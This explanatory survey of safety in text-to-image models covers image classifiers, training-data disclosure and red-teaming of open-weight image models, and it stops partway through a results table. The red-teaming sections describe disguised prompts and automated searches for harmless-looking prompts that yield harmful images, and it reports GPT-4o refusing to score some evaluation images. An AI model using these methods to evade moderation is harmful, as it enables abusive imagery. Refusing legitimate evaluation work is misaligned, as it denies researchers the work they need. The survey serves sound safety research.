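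Yousaf and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. After further training on prompts about violence and illegal activity, SAGE reduced harassment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.5% to 1.9% and illegal activity from 19.4% to 0.4%. But both studies used the same automatic classifier, which takes only the picture as input. It can detect that the pictures have become blander, but not an insult that depends on who the target is. The low rates are therefore good evidence about pictures that look harmful, but only weak evidence about other pictures.

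Suppressing text inside images has the same problem, because a phrase can be harmless in one image and offensive in another. The ToxicBench paper gives the example of "yellow fever", which is a disease on a hospital poster but can be a sexual remark about Asian people in another picture. Suppressing the phrase to prevent the remark would also spoil the poster.

Non-consensual intimate imagery is the hardest case, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A developer can suppress nudity in general, as Black Forest Labs did to some extent in FLUX.2's post-training, or suppress the faces of well-known people. Suppressing those faces doesn't protect a private person whose photograph the user uploads, so the developer has to rely on suppressing nudity, even for users who want it for lawful reasons.

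## Which safety tools and data records are public, and what is missing?

Developers who suppress a concept in a model need tools to check that it is gone, and people who build apps on the model need tools to catch what remains. In 2024, Park and colleagues complained that public solutions for image safety, and details about them, were lacking, so users couldn't control unwanted content. Several public tools now detect sexual or violent content in photographs, and most have published test results. Tools for drawings are less refined, and developers still disclose little about the images they train on.

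### Stable Diffusion's hidden list

Stable Diffusion's original image filter compares each finished picture with a list of forbidden concepts. Its developers didn't document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the method from the code. CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The filter then compares this with 17 stored embeddings, each made from a short piece of text:

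similarity = (image · concept) / (|image| × |concept|)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter blocks any picture whose score exceeds one. If a picture resembles one of three further "special care" concepts, the filter lowers these thresholds. For example, a picture that scores 0.19 against a threshold of 0.20 would normally pass, but the filter would block it if a special care match lowered the threshold to 0.18.

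The developers published the filter's embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by encoding long lists of candidates and looking for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the special care concepts were depictions of children. None covered violence or gore, so the filter allowed violent pictures, even of children. Someone using the filter in a children's app could not easily have known this.

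The filter also blocked some harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz, because CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW". The filter can also miss a small explicit detail in a busy scene, because one embedding summarises the whole picture.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared the filter with human judgement on 400 generated images. The filter agreed with the human labels 59% of the time, compared with 89% for a commercial moderation service. Part of that gap may come from unsafe content that the filter was not designed to detect.

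### Counting body parts

NudeNet detects individual body parts instead of classifying the whole image. The documentation from its developer, notai-tech, lists 18 labels, including exposed breasts, covered buttocks, bare feet, and male and female faces. For each part it finds, the program gives a position and a confidence score. Whoever runs it decides which labels count as nudity and sets the minimum confidence score. A bare male chest might count in a children's app, for example, but not on a swimming club's website.

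Published scores for NudeNet vary a great deal. Most are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the tool flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, labelled by hand in 11 categories of harm. NudeNet's F1 score on the sexual category was 0.62. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports a NudeNet F1 score of 0.76 on 1,054 images from the same category, with 74% precision and 78% recall. The teams may have used different versions of NudeNet or different cut-offs. Either way, saying that images were tested with NudeNet doesn't identify a single standard.

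This matters because researchers also use NudeNet to evaluate other safeguards. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) warns that using NudeNet both to steer a model and to score its images can bias the scores, because the steering may reduce only what NudeNet recognises. The paper therefore adds two independent judges, both vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. One of them, GPT-4o, refused to score some images, and the paper counts every refusal as unsafe.

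### Tools that read a policy

Newer public filters are vision-language models. The user supplies a written policy along with the picture, so a medical website can allow nudity without retraining the filter.

LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, *LlavaGuard*, 2024) covers nine categories, including nudity, hate, self-harm and animal cruelty. It gives a rating, a category and a written reason. To teach it to follow different policies, the researchers took images rated unsafe, changed the policy to allow the violated category and relabelled the images "safe". Human reviewers agreed with 88% of its ratings. Friedrich later used LlavaGuard as the main judge in *No Safe Dose*, where three other judges gave widely different estimates of how much of the same model's output was unsafe.

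Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) has 4 billion weights and covers three categories: explicit sexual content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons. It answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a picture breaks the policy, and converts the likelihoods of those two answers into a score:

score = (Yes^(1/T) + α) / (Yes^(1/T) + No^(1/T) + 2α)

Here "Yes" and "No" are the two likelihoods, T controls how sharply the score responds to them, and α pulls the score towards one half. If the likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.2, then with T = 1 and α = 0 the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. With α = 0.1 it is 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70. A children's app might block pictures that score above 0.2, and an art site only those above 0.8.

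*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has nine categories of harm, much like LlavaGuard's but with political content added. One mode only classifies images, taking 0.07 seconds each, while the other also explains its decisions and takes 0.3 seconds. Users can add a category without collecting harmful pictures by describing it and giving a few written examples.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has 13 categories, but it was designed for chatbots that discuss images (Chi, Karn and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, 2024). It checks whether a user's question or the chatbot's written reply is harmful, so it may not count a gruesome picture with an innocent question as harmful. When Helff and colleagues gave it pictures to judge, it identified fewer than 1% of the unsafe ones. Xu and colleagues tailored its instructions to each test, and it reached 88.9% accuracy on a collection of sexual images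 but 25.8% on one of weapons. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, is also built for conversations.

Licences restrict the use of some of these tools. Google releases ShieldGemma 2 under its own terms of use. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, doesn't grant rights to developers based in the European Union.

### Why the published scores disagree

The table compares each tool's score on its developers' own images with its score on images that another team collected. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on safe images and accuracy on unsafe images, so random guessing scores about 50%.

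| Tool | On its developers' images | On another team's images |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (7 billion weights) | 90.8% balanced accuracy | 80.4% accuracy, sexual images in UnsafeBench |
| ShieldGemma 2 | F1 of 88.6%, sexual images | F1 of 76.7%, sexual images in UnsafeBench |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | F1 of 93.8%, chatbot replies | 50.3% balanced accuracy, LlavaGuard's test |
| SafeVision (8 billion weights) | 92.0% accuracy | 71.4% accuracy, UnsafeBench |

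The measures differ, so the columns aren't exactly comparable, but every tool did worse on other teams' data than on its own, largely because the teams define "unsafe" differently. Google's team relabelled part of UnsafeBench under its own policy, which covers only explicit sexual content, and many images changed from unsafe to safe. On the new labels, ShieldGemma 2 beat LlavaGuard, with an F1 score of 64.2% against 42.1%. Panchal and colleagues kept the original labels, and LlavaGuard scored higher, with 84.6% against 76.7%.

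Panchal and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.8% for ShieldGemma 2, the same as a program would get by calling every image unsafe, since 683 of their 1,054 images were unsafe. Its precision and recall imply a slightly lower accuracy, 63.1%. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 94% of the unsafe images but also about 93% of the safe ones, which is strange for a tool with such a narrow policy. The cut-off or the instructions probably didn't suit it. The researchers were also testing their own commercial product, which came first, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

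Similar doubts apply to LlavaGuard's worst result, a score of zero when Xu and colleagues tested a larger version on a set of weapon pictures. LlavaGuard is designed to accept harmless pictures of weapons. When Helff and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs, it put 36,000 in the category for weapons and drugs but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. The zero may therefore partly reflect disagreement about whether a picture of a rifle is unsafe. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* argues that LlavaGuard has a deeper limitation, because it learned to switch its nine categories on and off but not to recognise new ones.

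Human disagreement also limits how well any tool can score. UnsafeBench's labellers had an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A tool that always matched one careful labeller would still be marked wrong whenever that person disagreed with the majority.

Text inside pictures remains a weakness. The ShieldGemma 2 team excludes harm that arises from combining words with a harmless image. Panchal and colleagues found 25 images in UnsafeBench that were unsafe mainly because of their text. ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 of them and LlavaGuard 14, but these figures are rough because there were so few images.

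### Drawings

Most of these tools learned from photographs. Qu and colleagues found that this matters when they compared results on real images with results on AI-generated ones, many of which were in an artistic style. These are the F1 scores for sexual content:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.78 | 0.68 |
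| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded (trained on AI-generated images) | 0.69 | 0.82 |

To test whether style was responsible, the researchers took photographs that the classifiers had correctly flagged and used Stable Diffusion to repaint them as oil paintings at six style strengths, discarding versions whose content had changed. The classifiers mislabeled unsafe pictures as safe more often as the style got stronger. Only 17 photographs passed the checks, but the trend was clear. An anime drawing is further from a photograph than most oil paintings are, so these tools may do even worse on the output of a model like Illustrious. MultiHeaded's result suggests that training on the right kind of picture largely solves the problem.

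In June 2023, DeepGHS, a group that publishes anime datasets and tools, released *anime_rating*, a classifier that sorts anime drawings into "safe", "r15" and "r18". Its files carry the permissive MIT licence. The versions listed on its model card are 65% to 74% accurate, and the card warns that the categories have no objective boundary and that the models can give only "rough judgments". A later DeepGHS classifier uses Danbooru's four ratings and is 75% to 84% accurate, depending on its size. animetimm's *Anime Tagger convformer_b36.dbv4-full* predicts the same four ratings along with more than 12,000 other tags.

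An accuracy of 84% doesn't show how serious the errors are, because rating an explicit picture as general counts the same as rating a general picture as sensitive, even though the first mistake is worse. A classifier trained on volunteers' ratings also learns their rating habits, so researchers can't use it to measure how often the volunteers were wrong. None of these rating scales separates gore from sex, and *InGuard* (2026) notes that gore needs its own tests because the labels of public classifiers differ so much.

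Even so, a rough classifier would have been enough to test Illustrious's rating tags and its GUIDED variant. Park and colleagues used another DeepGHS tool, CCIP, so they could also have used the group's rating classifier to count unwanted nudity. They were right that tools for detecting gore and rating images accurately were missing, but that doesn't explain why they published no safety figures.

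### Filters that come with the weights

Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open-weight models to detect images that are unlawful or infringe someone's rights. Its February 2026 account of its safeguards doesn't explain how the filters work or give figures for how many of these images they miss and how many acceptable ones they block. A business that installs the filters has to measure these error rates itself.

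Whether users must apply filters depends on the model. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires them. The smallest FLUX.2 models, which have 4 billion weights and are the easiest to run at home, come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not require filters.

The best filter depends on which mistakes do more harm. In the test by Panchal and colleagues, the popular FalconsAI classifier was right about 91% of the images it flagged as sexual, but it missed 59% of the sexual images in the set. That might suit an art site that wants few false alarms. A school would do better with a filter that catches more, even if it sometimes blocks a harmless picture, provided that a person can review the decision.

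### Tools built on known abuse material

Access to the most effective tools for finding CSAM is restricted. Many of these tools use hashes, short codes computed from an image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces a hash that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children keep lists of hashes for images they have confirmed as illegal. A company can check its own images against these lists without anyone having to look at them.

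Possessing the material is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary researcher can't collect examples to train or test a detector. The organisations also restrict the lists and software, because an offender who had both could check which files would escape detection. They generally give access to hotlines, the police and online services that pass a check. Some organisations also offer classifiers for material not yet catalogued. Thorn, a US nonprofit, sells one to companies, and Google provides one free to approved partners. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home will usually get none of these lists or tools.

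Hashes suit training data better than generated images. They match copies of pictures that have already been reported, but a model's output is new and has no match among them. A developer can use hashes to clean a dataset but still needs a classifier or human reviewers to test the finished model. The Internet Watch Foundation helped Black Forest Labs with its training data. Park and colleagues describe no comparable check on the training images for Illustrious.

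ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit launched in February 2025, tries to spread such technology by publishing free software for moderators. Its backers include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. Its projects include Osprey, which Discord built to apply rules to activity on a platform, and Coop, which helps people review reported content. These tools are useful to a small company that hosts an image generator and can't afford a large moderation team. They don't make the restricted hash lists public, and they have no effect on someone who runs a model privately.

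### What a data record should contain

Besides a filter to catch bad images, a developer who wants to build on someone else's model needs to know what data it was trained on. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who will maintain it. Question 16 asked whether the contents might offend or distress someone who looked at them directly. Q16, an image classifier that helps answer that question, is named after it.

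Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a document that describes a finished model. It should state what the model is for, what it isn't for, how the developers tested it and where it fails. Most models on Hugging Face now have a model card, though many contain little more than installation instructions and a few sample prompts.

For an image model, a useful record would include

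- where the images came from and how many came from each source;
- how many were sexual or violent, and which classifier or people decided;
- how many the developer removed, with an estimate of how many the filter missed;
- whether anyone checked the images against lists of known CSAM;
- how often the finished model produced prohibited images, with the test method.

A count of training images by rating would have answered several questions about Illustrious. The dropout calculation for its rating tags depends on the share of training images that are explicit. Onoma AI could have calculated that share in minutes from the tags it already had. Park and colleagues give the total number of images for each version, from 7.5 million to 20 million, but don't break it down by rating.

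### What happened to LAION-5B

LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German nonprofit LAION, was a public list of links to 5.85 billion images on the web, with their captions. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the early versions of the model on parts of it.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to CSAM. Thiel used LAION's own scores for sexual content to choose which links to check, then had the images checked with PhotoDNA and other detection tools so that he did not have to view them. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset.

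LAION re-released its LAION-5B dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It removed 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material, using hashes of links and images supplied by the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford. A second version also leaves out most other sexual content.

Those 2,236 links were about one in every 2.6 million. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one harmless image in 1,000 would have raised nearly 6 million false alarms on the original list, and people would have had to look through them all to find a few thousand real cases. Matching against known material avoids this, but it finds only what someone has already reported, so Re-LAION-5B can't be guaranteed clean. The repair also doesn't change models already trained on the original or copies of the old list.

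Nobody outside LAION could have found the problem if LAION had kept the list private. Other companies also gathered pictures from the web but never published a list, so outsiders can't check whether their datasets are cleaner than LAION-5B or much worse.

### What developers disclose now

Park and colleagues' report includes a table of ten other image models. They left the training data blank for about half, including Stable Diffusion XL, the model they had built on. At least one other entry looks wrong. It lists two research collections, with about 13 million images between them, as the training data for Stable Diffusion 3, but that model's developers had used those collections for small preliminary experiments.

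The next table compares what four developers wrote about their own models: the Illustrious report, Black Forest Labs' February 2026 account of FLUX.2, Stability AI's model card for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the technical report on the original Qwen-Image.

| Model | Where the images came from | What the developer filtered | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrious | Danbooru, plus an unstated number of synthetic images | Very small images and extreme shapes; as little else as possible | No results |
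| FLUX.2 | Not stated | Several kinds of nudity and pornography, and known CSAM; no amounts | About 3,800 prompts, with failure rates given only relative to the worst model |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1 billion images, from synthetic and public data | Says the public data was filtered; no amounts | Lists the harms tested; no results |
| Qwen-Image | Billions of images, divided into broad subjects such as nature and people | Sexual, violent and offensive images; no amounts | No results |

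Of the four models, Illustrious has the clearest account of its data sources and the weakest account of safety, while FLUX.2 has the clearest account of safety and the weakest account of its sources. None of the four accounts includes the number of unsafe images removed or the filter's error rate. Friedrich and colleagues found that the last 1% of unsafe training images accounts for about half of their effect, so models whose developers say only that they filtered the data could be very different.

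Test sets are also hard to share. Qu and colleagues release UnsafeBench only on request and for research. Xu and colleagues plan to control access to the images behind SafeVision and may withhold the most sensitive ones. These restrictions are reasonable for pictures of real people in distress, but they may leave independent developers without a good way to test a public filter.

### The European summary of training content

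The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The Act exempts open-source models from some other documentation requirements, but not from this one. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed and user data, any synthetic data, and the websites from which they copied the most content. Large companies must name the top 10% of sites by amount of content copied. Developers also describe how they removed illegal content, but the template has no field for how much lawful pornography or gore remains, which another developer would need to know to predict how the model behaves.

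Text-to-image models are covered if they are large enough. The Commission's guidelines use a rough threshold of 10²³ calculations during training. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours. On the chips of the time, which could manage at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, that gives

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

at full speed. Real training usually runs at less than half of that, so a model of this size would probably fall just below the line. FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion weights, is more likely to be above it.

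Someone who fine-tunes an existing model takes on the duty only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Almost all LoRAs and most anime fine-tunes would fall below this threshold, although they often have the most explicit training data.

Developers have to publish the summary on their own websites and wherever they distribute the model, so checking compliance means looking up each developer separately. None of the four documents in the table is such a summary. Illustrious v0.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out before the duty began, so their developers have until 2027 to publish one, if the duty applies to them. Qwen-Image came out two days after the duty began and FLUX.2 a few months later, so their developers are already required to publish one if the models are above the threshold.

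### The case against saying more

Developers have reasons not to disclose what is in their training data. A list of sources gives copyright owners the evidence they need to sue, and a company that reports finding CSAM in its data has to explain how it got there. A developer who searches for CSAM and reports it may end up in more trouble than one who never looked. Legal protection for developers who search in good faith and report what they find would help more than another documentation template.

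Disclosure can also help abusers. A list of links to illegal images helps people find them, even if its publisher meant it as a warning, and a detailed account of which requests a safeguard fails to stop helps people get around it. Stable Diffusion's developers gave a milder reason for hiding their filter's concepts: they wanted to spare users from explicit words. Rando and colleagues thought this was a valid point but that the drawbacks of hiding the list outweighed it. They recovered the list anyway, and hiding it kept app developers from learning that the filter ignored violence. They recommended that developers publish a regularly updated list of known weaknesses and a contact for reporting new ones, as is usual in computer security.

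That advice needs some adjusting for open weights. A company can fix a weakness in its own website before announcing it, but it can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It makes sense to publish the kind of failure and how often it occurs, and to share the working prompts only with vetted researchers.

Commercial secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because a model's advantage over its rivals depends largely on how its training images are chosen and captioned. Park and colleagues ask others who build on their work to specify their training methods, yet they postpone some details of their own quality labels to a later release. But a developer can keep its sources and captions secret and still publish the figures that matter most for safety, which are the share of explicit images, the number a filter removed and the rate at which it missed them. A competitor would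 learn almost nothing from these figures about how to make a better picture, and an abuser could not use them.

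## How are open-weight image models red-teamed?

Developers usually measure a model's failure rate by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model produce prohibited output. The developer of an open-weight model has to find the serious problems before release, because it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### The steps of a test

Suppose a small company is about to release a model that generates and edits pictures. A careful exercise would go through eight steps:

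1. Write the policy in enough detail that two people would apply it the same way. It should settle, for example, whether a swimsuit counts as undress.
2. Choose the threat models, which describe who might misuse the model, what they want and what they have. Someone with a colleague's photograph is a different threat from someone with only a keyboard.
3. Build prompts for each threat, and hide some of them from the people who will fix the model.
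4. Generate the images, and record the settings and the starting noise so that others can repeat the run.
5. Label the images, ideally with two or more people who don't know which model made them.
6. Compute the violation rate for each threat.
7. Fix the worst failures, usually by further fine-tuning.
8. Retest with the old prompts and the hidden ones, and check that ordinary pictures haven't got worse.

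The prompts fall into four kinds, which reveal different weaknesses.

| Kind of prompt | What it tests | Who might send it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Whether the model draws prohibited content when someone openly asks for it | Anyone who wants such content |
| Disguised request | Whether indirect or altered wording gets the same content | Someone willing to experiment |
| Innocent prompt | Whether the model adds prohibited content that nobody wanted | Any user, including a child |
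| Edit of an uploaded photograph | Whether the model turns a lawful picture into a prohibited one | Someone with a particular victim in mind |

The overall failure rate depends largely on the mix of prompts. If a model fails on 30% of disguised requests and 0.5% of innocent prompts, its overall rate is about 15% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 27% on a test with nine disguised requests for every innocent prompt. The overall rate is therefore not much use without the separate rates.

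Some testers count each image that breaks the policy as a failure, while others generate several images per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any of them breaks the policy. If each image has an independent 5% chance of failing, a prompt with five images has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of failing.

### Black Forest Labs' tests with Cinder

In February 2026, Black Forest Labs published an unusually detailed account of a pre-release test. It had hired Cinder to test five open-weight models: FLUX.2 [dev] and four smaller [klein] models with 4 to 9 billion weights. The test used about 3,800 prompts and focused on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

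The text-only prompts included direct requests, disguised requests, and descriptions that combined individually lawful features into a prohibited picture. Other prompts included one or more images and tested whether a model would undress a clothed person, change someone's apparent age, or combine people or pictures into a prohibited scene.

People, rather than classifiers, labelled the outputs. They also recorded how a model had avoided a request, for example by ignoring it, cropping the picture or obscuring part of the picture. Black Forest Labs used this information to improve its fine-tuning.

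Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development. It also ran the same evaluation on leading open-weight models from other companies, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded. Black Forest Labs reports three main results:

- Its five released models had over 10 times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models.
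- Fine-tuning after the main training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints.
- The [klein] models, which the company expects people to run locally most often, had the fewest vulnerabilities. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 had the most.

The company used the rival models to judge how much risk a new release would add. Someone who can already download a poorly protected model gains less from the release of a better protected one. This argument is reasonable, but a new model may make more convincing abusive images even if it makes them less often. Also, if every developer compares itself with the least careful rival, a model can look safe while failing often.

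### What the results leave open

The largest gap is the lack of absolute failure rates. Black Forest Labs published each model's rate only as a share of HunyuanImage 3.0's. If HunyuanImage failed on half of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its rate would fail on 5%, and someone who tried 20 such prompts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. If HunyuanImage failed on 2%, the other model would fail on 0.2% and the chance would be about 4%. The reductions from fine-tuning are equally hard to interpret without the starting rates. If a model failed on 40% of prompts before fine-tuning, a 77% reduction would leave a failure rate of 9.2% and a 98% reduction would leave 0.8%.

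Cinder's results also guided the fine-tuning that later rounds of testing evaluated. This is sensible, but a model can improve more on familiar kinds of attack than on new ones. The company doesn't say whether the final round used prompts that its engineers had never seen. The rival models weren't fine-tuned on Cinder's results, so the comparison may favour FLUX.2.

Cinder is a separate company, but Black Forest Labs commissioned the work and decided which figures to publish. Models that can't edit pictures faced only the text attacks, so the comparison wasn't identical for every model. The evaluation didn't directly measure the effects of fine-tuning the model or attaching a LoRA. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power needed for such changes.

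These results don't carry over to FLUX 3, a new model family. Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3 Image Klein in October 2026 with comparisons of quality and speed. It gained 91 Elo points over FLUX.2 [klein] 9B for generating images, which means people would prefer its picture about 63% of the time, and 70 points for editing. It also accepts up to ten reference images. Both changes make a new test more important, because a model that better preserves a face while changing the rest of a photograph may also be better at making NCII.

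The official documentation for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Qwen-Image and Illustrious gives no safety results. Park and colleagues' "Safety control and Red-Teaming" section is one paragraph long and describes no tests.

### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a model passed all 3,800 prompts, which is not something Black Forest Labs claims. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

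(1 − p)³⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,800 ≈ 0.08%

That is low for one attempt, but someone running a model at home can make thousands. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

FLUX 3 Image Klein takes about four seconds per image on a top gaming card, according to Black Forest Labs, so 1,000 attempts would take a little over an hour.

The 0.08% limit is also optimistic. If the prompts divide equally between text and image inputs and between NCII and CSAM, each of the four groups has only 950 prompts, and a clean result in one group is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.3%. Prompts are also rarely independent. If the 3,800 were really 380 ideas, each reworded ten times with the same result, the limit would be 0.8%. Labellers can also miss violations, and if they caught only 80% of them, the original limit would rise to 0.1%.

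The calculation also covers only prompts like those in the test. An abuser can reuse or refine a prompt that works, rather than picking prompts at random from a tester's list.

Ruling out rarer failures takes far more images. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.001% would require about 300,000 images with no failures. At ten seconds per image, one person would need over 800 hours to label them. This is a strong reason to use a classifier instead, although the results then depend on its accuracy.

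### Searching for innocent prompts that go wrong

Automated red-teaming uses one AI model to write prompts and others to judge the results. *ART* (2024) introduced an early such system for image models. Its developers wanted to protect ordinary users, so they looked for harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures.

They began by searching a public gallery of AI images for 81 keywords in seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. They kept about 15,600 prompts that had passed three text classifiers but whose images at least one image classifier had flagged. They used these examples to train two models, which then worked in a loop:

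1. The writer, a language model, produces a prompt for a chosen category.
2. The image model under test draws it.
3. The guide, a vision-language model, looks at the picture and suggests how to change the prompt.
4. The writer revises the prompt, and the loop repeats.

A separate set of classifiers evaluated the results afterwards. Four checked each prompt, and six checked five images for every prompt judged safe. Such a prompt counted as a success if any of the six flagged at least one of its images.

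*ART* ran the loop for 50 rounds, five times per category. Success rates averaged 56% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% on version 2.1 and 63% on Stable Diffusion XL, all without safety filters or concept suppression. Ordinary photograph captions succeeded only 6% of the time on version 1.5. The search therefore found real differences between prompts, but the 56% doesn't measure the risk an ordinary user faces, because the program was searching for prompts that would succeed.

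The success rule was generous, since a prompt counted as a success if any of six classifiers flagged any of its five images, which gave it 30 chances. The classifiers also disagreed. One of them, Q16, flagged 400 of the violence images, while a version retrained on other people's labels flagged 248. *ART* acknowledges that judgments of harm depend on culture. The data for the original Q16 was labelled mostly by North Americans, and the data for the retrained version by three researchers from Asia.

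A newer system, ADVPIE, needs no special training. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, pair an off-the-shelf prompt writer with a judge that scores both the prompt and the picture from −1 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The program combines the two scores:

score = 0.8 × image harm − 0.2 × prompt harm

If a picture scores 0.9 and its prompt −0.8, the combined score is 0.72 + 0.16 = 0.88. An openly harmful prompt that scores 0.8 and produces the same picture gets a combined score of only 0.56. The program stores its most successful prompts, compares its two latest attempts, and gives a bonus to words that have tended to appear in high-scoring prompts. It reduces the bonus for words it has used repeatedly, so that it keeps looking for new weaknesses.

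Ma and colleagues started with 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 categories and refined each one over 20 rounds, making three images per round. An attempt succeeded if the prompt passed OpenAI's text moderation tool and a judge found at least one image harmful. The researchers repeated the scoring with three automated judges. In a smaller study, three people judged whether each prompt looked harmless and whether its image was harmful.

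| Model under test | Gemma 3 | LlavaGuard | Google SafeSearch | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |

The choice of judge changes the FLUX result almost fiftyfold. SafeSearch covers a narrow range of content, mainly adult and violent, and flags it sparingly, so its figures are probably too low. Gemma 3's figures may be too high, because the same model guided the search and the program could learn which images Gemma flags. LlavaGuard was not used in the search, and it still found far more harm than people did.

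Ma and colleagues conclude that their prompts "reliably elicit harmful visual content", which is hard to reconcile with the 11% success rate they found when people judged the results. On FLUX, all three people judged the prompt successful in only 2% of cases, while at least one did in 37%. People's judgments may differ from the classifiers' partly because people found the prompts less innocent than the moderation tool did.

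The human results also cast doubt on the benefit of safety training. The two safety-trained models fail about half as often as the others according to the automated classifiers, but no less often according to the majority of human raters. The human study had only 220 prompt-image pairs per model and method, so differences of a few points mean little, but an advantage as large as the one the classifiers found should have been visible.

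The comparison between search methods is more convincing. On FLUX, ADVPIE succeeded more often than ART, by 49.6% to 31.4% according to LlavaGuard and by 11.0% to 5.5% according to the majority of people. A published success rate also depends on when the tester stopped searching. On the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, ADVPIE's rate rose until about 250 rounds, while the main test used 20.

Automated search can run on every checkpoint, and it finds problems that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But it adapts its prompts to each model, so two models are never tested in quite the same way. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the technique could help people get past moderation.

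### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark gives every model the same prompts. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built one, *T2ISafety*, that covers toxicity, privacy and fairness. They wrote a policy with 44 categories, based on regulations and companies' usage rules. They then collected 70,000 prompts from public datasets, removed duplicates, and used language models to sort the prompts into categories by vote.

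ImageGuard is a classifier that automatically scores the images models generate from 2,669 test prompts. It was trained on 68,000 generated and real images. Two people labelled each image, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Of the test prompts, 1,787 cover toxicity, which here includes sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images. Another 646 cover privacy, including pictures of public figures and identity documents.

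Li and colleagues report the share of safe images, and the rest are violations. For toxicity, the violation rate was 47% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 41% for version 2.1, 40% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 17% for Stable Diffusion XL.

Stable Diffusion XL was thus the safest of these models on T2ISafety, although it had been the easiest to exploit in *ART*'s test. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because T2ISafety used fixed prompts on harmful subjects, while ART's program looked for harmless-looking prompts that worked on each model. The tests also used different judges. A buyer who saw only one of the tests could misjudge how the model would behave in another setting.

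SDXL-Turbo, a faster model derived from Stable Diffusion XL, had a violation rate of 49%, almost three times that of the original. Black Forest Labs' [klein] models, also faster derivatives, did better than FLUX.2 [dev]. A developer therefore has to test each version it releases, since the result for one may not apply to another.

The team also tested several safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows violation rates for toxicity overall and for three of its categories. Safe Latent Diffusion works during sampling, and the others change the model's weights.

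| Safeguard | All toxicity | Sexual | Violence | Illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 60.9% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
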